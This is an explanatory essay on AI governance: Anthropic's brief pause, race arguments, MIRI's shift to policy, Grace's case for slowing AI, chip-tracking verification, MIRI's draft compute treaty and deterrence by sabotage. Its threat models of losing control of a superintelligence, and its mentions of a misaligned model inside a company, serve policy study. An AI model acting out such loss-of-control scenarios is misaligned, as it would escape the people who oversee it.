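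The mathematician Olle Häggström was scornful of the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's wish for a slower pace to braking to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrected the 50 to 85.

Outsiders also had no way to confirm how much Anthropic had given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. That step is easier to see from outside and probably costs more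 in lost sales. It protects the public from people who would misuse the models, but it does little about a misaligned model inside the company.

### The companies' case for acting alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one company's restraint can do some good without a law. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company publishes safety methods that others can copy, and its reputation attracts talented people, which pushes competitors to match it. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it.

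This mechanism works best for measures that are easy to adopt and visible. A competitor can publish a risk report within weeks to please recruits. It has much less reason to copy a six-month delay, because it can gain more by using those months to overtake the company that delayed. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over others when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

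He rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, a stop would delay the benefits, and he believes people can build AI safely. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated part of this reasoning with numbers. If the future has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60 per cent when somebody else does, Anthropic makes things worse by dropping out.

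The calculation is right if the other companies carry on regardless and Anthropic is the safer builder. Dai's objection applies here too, since the head of every company could put their own firm at 80 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a pause would lead other companies to pause or a legislature to act.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. In November 2026 he also praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they understood their models better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI published its own scores to start the process, but Pachocki did not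 say where the first limit should be. If every developer joined and complied, a shared limit would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, as the rule does in the example with two companies.

Many of the people who would have to carry out these promises doubt that companies can do so alone. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of setting a slower pace.

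## The neglect of policy work and of slowing AI down

In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to help set a slower pace for AI development, an approach that the founders of alignment research had mostly ruled out. Until 2023 the field put most of its effort into technical work, some into studying governments, and very little into persuading anyone to slow down.

### Local and majoritarian strategies

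Yudkowsky (2008) explained this preference in a chapter for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophic risks. He sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- a local strategy needs enough talent, money and determination in one place to finish a particular task;
- a majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the members of the UN, to act in a certain way;
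- a unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a single defector can defeat it.

Yudkowsky argued that majoritarian strategies had sometimes worked, but that they took decades, some luck, and a public already willing to listen. He warned that history books describe the movements that succeeded and leave out the far larger number that achieved nothing. In his view, people should not start such a campaign unless they would give their whole lives to it, and even one life would not be enough. He thought raising $100 million was hard but "vastly easier" than bringing about a global political change.

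He applied the same scheme to technology. Speeding up a technology is a local strategy, because a small group can do it. Slowing down a dangerous technology requires a majoritarian strategy, which is difficult, and halting one usually requires a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible. By this reasoning, building a Friendly AI was the practical choice.

Yudkowsky did see a possible use for laws. A legislature could make researchers publish their methods for keeping an AI Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Some researchers would still make mistakes, but that might not matter if the well-behaved AIs could contain the others. However, if the first AI to pass some threshold could overpower everything else, one careless builder could cause a catastrophe. He thought that nature determined which of these was true, and that people could not change it.

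He expected sharp jumps in intelligence, so he prepared for a single dominant AI. He also presented this as the safer choice. If no jump came, researchers could switch to a majoritarian strategy and still use their technical work, whereas a plan designed for slow progress would fail disastrously if there was a jump.

This argument leaves out the time that a majoritarian strategy takes. If a political campaign needs decades, a group that waits to see how AI develops before starting one may not have enough time left. The comparison with $100 million also covers only the difficulty of getting started. Yudkowsky called the technical problem extremely difficult, so a group could raise the money and still have little chance of success.

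The number of people who must cooperate to halt AI development also depends on what it takes to build AI. As long as only a few companies can afford the data centres, a halt needs the cooperation of only the states where those companies and their chips are.

### How much policy work there was

The early field did little policy work, even when its members had ideas for governments. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed work on better institutions but described their own institute's activities as research, education and conferences. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an online series from the early 2010s, discussed options such as raising awareness of safety, forming a Friendly AI team, studying ways to confine an AGI, and speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A small group could begin any of these without involving a legislature.

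In 2013, Kaj Sotala, a researcher who worked with MIRI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published the first broad survey to take regulation seriously. They covered constraints on an AI's behaviour and five ways society could respond: doing nothing, fitting AGIs into existing law and economics, regulating research, merging people with machines, and giving up AGI research. They argued that doing nothing made sense only for someone confident that AGI was remote, that it posed no great risk, that early work would be useless, or that human extinction would not matter.

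Sotala and Yampolskiy also explained why ordinary law might not be enough. Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely beside AGIs that respected property rights. In reply, they cited Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. People might similarly keep their legal rights but lose their livelihoods. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favoured regulating AGI research, though they were unsure what form the rules should take.

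Four years later, when he was starting the governance group at FHI, Dafoe told an effective altruism conference in Boston that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years before, when only a handful of people worked on safety full time. He expected governments to become more involved at some point, and he gave a reason for technical researchers to care. Alignment may not be very hard if developers have time to test a finished system thoroughly, but it may be almost impossible if they don't. How much time they have depends on how hard companies and countries are racing.

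Dafoe's experience also suggests that academic career pressures contributed to the neglect, independently of any confidence in governments. Political science doctoral students who heard his talks took the danger seriously, and one joked that there was no longer any need to quit smoking. But someone at Yale asked Dafoe how he could be empirical about events that had not happened, and a young political scientist who needed publications had good reason to study something else.

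The field then grew quickly from a very small base. In August 2018, Dafoe's *AI Governance* set out a research agenda covering the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the institutions that would govern it best. In an 80,000 Hours interview that year, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he put his group at almost a dozen people. GovAI's report for 2018 still described the field as in its infancy, and by 2019 GovAI was running a fellowship to bring in newcomers.

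Others worked on rivalry between states. The Foresight Institute, a charity that studies future technologies, held a meeting on it in 2018. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) wrote up the discussion in *Artificial General Intelligence*, with contributors from FHI, the Future of Life Institute and several companies.

The biggest investment came in January 2019, when Jason Matheny, a former head of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years, and the average of $11 million a year was several times what MIRI and FHI together spent in 2014. However, CSET mostly studied topics such as chip supply chains, skilled migration and Chinese AI policy, so its budget is a poor measure of how much anyone spent on governing superintelligence.

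The available headcounts suggest that only a minority worked on policy, but that the work was not abandoned. By one estimate, there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017, and a year later Dafoe's group alone was more than a third of that size. Policy specialists made up at most a quarter of the field in 2022, and non-technical staff made up about 45 per cent by 2025. The literature had also grown. *Advanced AI governance*, a 2023 review, covers proposals ranging from using existing laws to temporary or permanent pauses.

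Pauses had received much less attention than other kinds of policy, even from people who expected states to act. In 2017, an audience member asked Dafoe why humanity should build something with a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. Dafoe pointed to benefits such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease. He added that stopping AI progress was "politically infeasible", and that he would not consider it a viable strategy even if the risks outweighed the benefits.

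In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020, first drafted in 2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn went further and treated speed as partly desirable. They wanted to identify policies that people with different values would have more reason to support if superintelligence were coming, such as more effort on safety and better ways for countries to coordinate. But they also wanted progress to come soon enough to benefit people now alive, since superintelligence might end ageing. People who care a great deal about their own or their family's survival would have reason to object to a thirty-year delay, which could be fatal.

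Bostrom and colleagues thought that one actor with a decisive strategic advantage might stabilise the world if countries could not coordinate. The same idea that made a pivotal act attractive to MIRI is therefore also in one of the main early papers on public policy.

### Grace on the refusal to consider slowing down

By late 2022 Katja Grace had spent months asking people in AI safety why they did not try to slow AI down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with an imaginary conversation based on their answers. In it, some people try to save the world by designing a perfectly good, godlike AI, and give up after a decade and a half. When someone suggests stopping others from building the dangerous kind, they call the idea of coordinating so many people delusional.

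Grace accused the field of a double standard. She said researchers took the great difficulty of alignment as a reason to try harder, but took the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason to stop thinking about it. She accepted that many people tried not to speed AI up and that some planned to coordinate a slowdown later, but she saw no serious attempt to slow AI at the time. She also said that she had seen only a small part of a large community.

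People had given her many reasons, some of which the blogger Scott Alexander had already collected:

- the most careful countries and companies would slow down most, and reckless ones would get ahead;
- the whole world would have to agree, including countries that are "large, scary, and hard to talk to";
- a campaign would betray friends at AI companies, whose goodwill safety researchers needed;
- any delay would be short, and everyone would die a few years later anyway;
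- regulators did not understand advanced AI and would write the wrong rules;
- faster progress now might be smoother, and would give safety researchers better systems to study.

She suspected other motives as well. Some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from old age. Others hated sounding like Luddites, enjoyed working out how minds function, or disliked opposing somebody else's project. The phrase "slow down AI" also made people think of sabotage and terrorism, although it could also mean asking laboratories to agree on when they would pause.

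Grace's main reply was that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Worries about safety or ethics have also slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or genetic enhancement, although enhancement might make its people more competitive and no treaty coordinates the restraint. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

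Technologies can also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans were then dying of bacterial illnesses each year. If such a valuable discovery could be neglected for eleven years, economic pressure to develop technologies may be weaker than people assume.

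These cases refute the idea that people will always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because governments did not think a rival would gain a military advantage by developing a strep vaccine first. Nuclear weapons, also on Grace's list, are closer to AI in this respect. States have limited their spread, but nine countries have them. Human enhancement is probably her best example because it offers a national advantage, but that advantage would take a generation to appear, while a new AI model can earn money within weeks.

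Grace also thought people had too narrow a view of coordination. People all over the world avoid eating sand without signing an agreement, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If AI would probably kill the people who built it, accurate information about that danger could largely replace a treaty. Where the danger was less certain, disapproval might spread from person to person, or many countries might separately pass similar laws.

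The fear of losing a race did not persuade her either. In her simplest models, as in the calculation for Miller's two militaries, racing made sense only if the risk of disaster was small enough or the other side was already racing. She then tried a more detailed case that seemed to favour speed. In it, an unaligned AGI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing extinction, and a rival was putting all its effort into speed and none into safety. A player who did the same had an even chance of finishing first, while a player who worked only on safety had no chance. Half of the player's progress on safety would also protect the rival's system.

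In Grace's model the player should still work only on safety. The rival would then certainly win, but with a system halfway to full safety. If that halves the danger, the risk of extinction falls from 7 to 3.5 per cent. The model also included some chance that the rival would use its victory badly, but this was too small to reverse the result. She had invented the numbers and did not trust them. She argued that the right choice depends on quantities most people had never tried to estimate, such as how much of one side's safety research the other would use.

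She argued that even ignorant regulators could slow AI down, because slowing an activity does not require understanding it well, just as breaking a car takes less knowledge than building one. The American directive against Anthropic's models in June 2026 fits her argument but also shows its limit. The directive did not restrict training, which shows that a rule by officials who misunderstand the danger can obstruct a great deal without making anyone safer.

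Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, had predicted that regulation to slow AGI would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that AI researchers would come to see safety researchers as enemies. Grace replied that many AI researchers shared the concern about AI risk, since in surveys their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 to 10 per cent. Byrnes seems to have been wrong about voters, judging by the local ballots on data centres in 2026. He was more accurate about business, as the phone calls that shortened Trump's proposed review period show.

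### The fear of starting a race

Some people avoided officials because they expected them to react too strongly. Anyone who explains that a superintelligence could defeat every army also gives generals a reason to want one. Yudkowsky had this in mind in 2021 when he worried about opportunists in government. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that developers in a race would spend less on control research, refuse to delay for testing, and reject any safeguard that used a lot of computing power or made the system less useful.

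The fear was reasonable, but researchers could do little about it by staying silent, because officials learned about AI's power mainly from its products. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. China's national AI plan followed in July 2017, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment". Alignment researchers could not have kept AlphaGo secret, but they could decide whether to warn officials who were excited by it about the danger.

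How people describe the danger may affect how governments react. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, one participant argued against telling governments that the main threat was criminals or enemies using superintelligence. That description implies that people can control such a system, which makes it seem important for good people to build it first. Governments that believed nobody could control it would not have this reason to hurry. American policy in 2026, which focuses on hackers and China, is consistent with this argument.

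Miles Brundage, who worked on policy research at OpenAI until 2024, answered part of the fear by pointing out that AI policy is not the same as slowing AI. AI policy includes laws that make companies report serious incidents, which need not delay anybody, and the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed research up. Conversely, Anthropic put off a training run in November 2026 without any government telling it to. Someone who thought a slowdown hopeless or harmful therefore still had plenty of reasons to work on policy.

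### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI lost confidence in its own research well before it gained any confidence in governments. In its end-of-year statement for 2024, MIRI says it first cut back its alignment programme in late 2020 and 2021. It then spent about two years looking for a better plan and moved into communications and policy in 2023.

The evidence for the change came partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the first versions of ChatGPT, which were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected. These staff came to think that developers might reach a catastrophic AGI with few or no new ideas, which would leave less time for alignment research. The rest of the evidence concerned people, and MIRI gave particular weight to public warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, because these warnings made the fear of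 extinction more respectable among other researchers.

The response from Washington surprised MIRI most. Harlan Stewart, who joined its communications team around that time, recounts that Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. In December 2023, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was one of only sixteen guests at a Senate forum called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Ten years earlier, MIRI was commissioning studies of how officials might one day react to AI.

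These events showed that senators were paying attention and understood some of the issue, but they had not yet limited AI. MIRI recognised this and expected that public opinion would have to shift much further. It also thought that policy work could be useful even if it failed at first. If an AI disaster killed many people but not everyone, frightened politicians would look for proposals, and it would help if somebody had already written them.

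The new policy depended heavily on MIRI's technical pessimism. A participant who defended MIRI's position in the discussion wrote that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. So someone more hopeful about alignment could have agreed with everything MIRI now said about governments and still stayed in technical research.

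Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the strategy. She supported a short push on policy but thought MIRI was best at research. In her view, regulators mainly lacked sound technical work, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether companies met them. She wanted to address government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies with evidence from experiments, rather than the public with philosophical arguments. She expected more from these two groups over the next one to three years than from substantial regulation.

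Her forecast has been fairly accurate for the US government and less accurate for the EU. MIRI adopted part of her proposal. In April 2024 it announced a technical governance team, which began with Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett and aimed to have five to eight members by the end of the year. Its tasks included finding weaknesses in company safety frameworks, answering requests for comment from US, EU and UN bodies, and advising policymakers.

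Other critics thought MIRI had given up on alignment too soon. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions. On this view, their twenty years of failure was weak evidence that the problem was beyond reach. Physicists in the late nineteenth century similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the substance thought to carry light, and the problem looked hopeless until Einstein discarded the assumption that light needed one. Another critic said that MIRI's despair had discouraged young researchers who might have solved the alignment problem.

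Wei Dai supported a pause but thought MIRI was claiming too much certainty. He put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50 per cent. Even if alignment succeeded, he saw a 50 per cent chance that people would lose most of the future's value in some other way, which brought the total risk to about 75 per cent. He considered this more than enough to justify a pause. He feared that if MIRI told the public that alignment was nearly impossible and was then proved wrong, everyone who had called for a pause would lose credibility too.

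The change also brought legal and financial difficulties. MIRI is a tax-exempt charity, and American law limits how much such charities may lobby. MIRI had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and at the end of 2024 it had reserves of about $16 million, enough for roughly two years. It did not know whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund policy work. Earlier groups that considered policy work would have faced the same uncertainty, and they had smaller reserves.

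MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring for its new teams, according to a member of staff who was replying to a reader's complaint that the 2024 statement gave barely any details of the year's work. The larger results came later. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft of the treaty that MIRI wants governments to sign.

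This campaign started very late by the standard Yudkowsky set in 2008, when he said that a majoritarian strategy takes decades. The median MIRI researcher in 2023 expected AGI in nine years. An earlier start might not have achieved much, since the White House considered superintelligence in 2016 and decided not to act on it. But it would have given MIRI time to find staff, donors and allies before politicians became interested.

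### What policy work is worth once states have noticed

A simple model shows how beliefs about states affect the value of different kinds of policy work. Let *n* be the chance that states notice the danger in time without extra effort, *c* the chance that a project improves their response once they have noticed, and *G* the value of a good response. The project is then worth *n* × *c* × *G*. A researcher who fully accepts the passivity assumption sets *n* close to zero, so the product is close to zero however good the project is.

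That formula applies to work on shaping rules, such as drafting a safety standard. Raising the alarm, by contrast, matters only if states would otherwise not notice AI, and the probability of that is 1 − *n*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good response from states is worth 100 points and any other outcome is worth nothing. Let *n* be the probability that states notice the danger without a campaign to alert them. If they notice, a project to shape the rules has a 2 per cent chance of turning a poor response into a good one, so it is worth 2*n* points. A campaign to raise the alarm has a 10 per cent chance of alerting states that would have missed the danger, and alerted states respond well 30 per cent of the time, so it is worth 3(1 − *n*) points.

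| Chance that states notice anyway | Value of raising the alarm (points) | Value of shaping the rules (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 95 per cent | 0.15 | 1.9 |

Raising the alarm is worth more than thirteen times as much as shaping regulation when states are unlikely to notice AI, because they will probably never write the rules. The two are worth the same when the chance that states notice is 60 per cent, and shaping the rules is worth about thirteen times as much when states are almost certain to notice, because they already know what they would be warned about. Matthew Barnett's advice to work on the quality of regulation follows from his belief that states would regulate anyway.

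The risk of a race can make the campaign to raise the alarm do more harm than good. Suppose that states that notice respond well 30 per cent of the time, race 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise do nothing that matters. If a good response gains 100 points and a race loses 100, noticing is worth 30 − 40, or −10 points on average. If the chance that states notice anyway is 10 per cent, the campaign is worth −0.9 points.

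But a race also makes it more valuable to shape the rules. A project that turns a race into a good response gains 200 points instead of 100. With the same 2 per cent chance of success, and a 95 per cent chance that states notice anyway, its expected value is 3.8 points. The fear of starting a race was therefore a reason to stay quiet only while states were ignorant, and became a reason to work on policy once they had noticed.

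The answer depends on what states are supposed to notice. By December 2026 they were all paying attention to AI, so *n* for attention was close to 1. It was much lower for the belief that nobody may be able to control a superintelligence, because only some officials seem to hold it. A campaign to spread that belief still counts as raising the alarm, and may be quite valuable. This is the best defence of MIRI's communications work after 2023.

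The chance of improving the response may also fall as more people notice. In 2016 a researcher with a good proposal would have had few competitors but also few readers. By 2026 the largest AI companies were lobbying over the same rules. Suppose their involvement cut a project's chance of success from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Shaping the rules would then be worth only about half a point if states were almost certain to notice, compared with one point at even odds and with little competition.

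Policy work is therefore most effective when people are ready by the time officials first become interested, before every company has sent lobbyists. Getting ready takes years, because people have to learn how chips, models and legislatures work and earn the trust of those who write the rules. GovAI's fellowship and CSET were early investments in this preparation, and they made sense only to donors who expected states to notice AI.

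## Research that counts on states to act

Work on the rules for AI is useful only if states write good rules and enforce them. Several kinds of research go further and make state action part of the plan, though the action they require varies widely. A treaty requires rival governments to give up an advantage together, while deterrence requires only that they fear one another. A national AI project requires one ambitious government, and a public research institute requires little more than a budget and the cooperation of a few companies.

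### Counting chips and checking their use

Any limit on AI training needs a way to detect violations, and researchers have mostly focused on monitoring chips. Chips are easier to track than ideas because a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, which few companies can make and which use a great deal of power.

Governments could find the chips by following sales records from the factory onwards, looking for unusual power consumption, and protecting insiders who report hidden sites. Working out what a chip was used for last month is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would keep a record of every large training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of a run to see whether the fingerprints matched. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify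 and enforce AI agreements, cites this proposal.

Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by checking a random sample of chips. If a country used 1 per cent of its chips for the run and inspectors checked 300 at random, the chance of missing all the chips used for the run would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. This method works only for chips on the inspectors' list.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole data centre instead of single chips by recording the traffic on its link to the outside world. The recordings give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but somebody still has to analyse it, and the method does not help find undeclared chips, which researchers call "dark compute". *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place, including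 whether anyone could train a leading model under the sea and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site.

Governments could start with ordinary visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, with nuclear monitoring as a precedent, but inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. The strictest audits, which would add destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. States may also dislike the methods that work best. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspections as well established but invasive. Checking whether a customer's declared use fits its line of business is unintrusive, but a careful cheat could probably prepare a plausible story.

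The US Congress is considering a modest version of chip tracking to stop smuggling to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes smuggling on a scale that undermines US export controls. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way to reveal illegal diversion, such as a location signal or regular audits at the customer's site. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's own staff had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

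A House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in November negotiators were discussing whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the Act provides for "periodic" audits, and a smuggler who knows the date of an audit can move the chips beforehand. She also objected that the government would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

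*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the same tools could later support an international agreement. That seems technically right, but export tracking requires very little of the United States politically, because Washington learns where foreigners keep their chips without showing Beijing anything about American data centres. Under an agreement, Beijing would need information about those data centres too.

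### MIRI's four scenarios

The technical governance team that Thiergart and Peter Barnett started at MIRI plans for the possibility that states will cooperate, without assuming that they will. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 research questions, sort them by what governments might do, and rate how dangerous each course would be.

| Scenario | What states do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
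|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | Washington races to superintelligence and tries to control everyone else's AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states keep AI weak by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

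These ratings are the team's own judgement, and some follow from how it defines the scenarios. The team rates the risk of loss of control as low under the halt because the scenario assumes the halt holds. If one country secretly broke it, the danger might be as great as in an open race. The team counts the difficulty of carrying out a halt as a drawback but does not include it in the ratings.

In their May 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher thought the light-touch arrangement could not last, because governments would step in once AI affected national security. Thirteen months later, in June 2026, the United States imposed restrictions for national security reasons. The forecast gives little indication of whether governments will step in to prevent a loss of control.

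Many of the team's questions are practical, such as how fast the computing power needed for a dangerous model is falling, how governments could monitor the chips they know about, and what officials should do in the first days of an AI emergency. This work would be useful even to a government that had not decided to halt anything. Better security at AI companies, for example, helps with both a halt and a national project.

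### The draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 shows what a halt would require. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft sets these limits, in arithmetic operations:

| Activity | Rule |
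|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training with less than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

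The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold for reporting under Biden's order. Some existing models exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit that was too high could be fatal.

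Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on clusters would affect few private individuals. Its purpose is to make large secret runs too slow. Sixteen chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would need four years to reach 10^24 operations but only five months to reach 10^23. The limit therefore protects much better against secretly training a large new model than against secretly improving an old one.

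The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. Better methods have been cutting the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and training it would not require approval. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. So the draft bans research that advances general AI, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. The ban is still a severe restriction, and checking compliance would be much harder than checking a data centre.

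The United States and China would run the agreement together, each with a veto. Its technical director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries agreed. Countries outside the agreement could not own large numbers of AI chips. Members would respond to anyone who built superintelligence anyway with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the project.

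The draft gives reasons for wanting every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. They modelled the text on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members and probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. An agreement on superintelligence could fail if even one country built it anyway.

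Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, so their appendix begins with smaller steps, such as measures to build confidence and openness between countries. By December 2026, no government had taken up the draft, and neither superpower had offered to let the other inspect its data centres. The work depends on what leaders will do after they change their minds, so their present inaction does not show that it is misguided. But it will have no value if they never change their minds, or do so only after a dangerous model exists. The draft mainly covers training, and the team admits that controlling the use of a dangerous finished model would need more invasive measures.

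### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that would never sign such a treaty might still stop a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its plan on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The plan completely rejects the assumption that states will stay passive, because it expects them to attack one another's computers rather than do nothing.

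According to this argument, a country that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless, or it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project. They would also have the means, since large data centres are hard to hide and AI companies are easy to spy on. If every government understands this, the argument goes, none will try to build superintelligence alone.

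Hendrycks and colleagues named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as paying an insider to spoil a training run. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks, and finally to missile strikes on data centres or their power supplies. To keep this from accidentally turning into a war, states would explain in advance what would provoke them, and build their data centres far from cities.

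Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that nuclear deterrence rests on an unmistakable signal, such as a missile launch, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe. A government that does not believe in superintelligence will not risk a war over it. A Chinese leader might also think that accepting American dominance was safer than sabotaging an American data centre, because the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

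Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation because sabotage comes first and is meant to prevent the danger, as in American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. They also suggest that states could draw the line at a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human researchers involved. They argue that vaguer threats can work too, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a military response.

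Hendrycks and Khoja's line is unclear because companies would cross it gradually. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading developers, and a foreign spy would find it hard to tell when humans had stopped contributing. MIRI's David Abecassis also doubted that a rival would have time to respond, because the last stage might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think most forecasts put it at months to years.

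Sabotage also needs good information. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold observes that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials even though their agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years. A country could miss a real breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. Spying also carries its own risk, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may bring home its methods as well.

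*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, raised a further objection: a government loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values winning at 100 and having no project at 0, and that sabotage succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Racing is then worth 10, which is better than giving up. If a failed attempt also costs the country 20, through wasted money or a wider conflict, racing is worth 10 − 18, or −8. In this example, the threat deters only because sabotage could lead to something worse than losing the project, and that possibility also makes the strategy dangerous.

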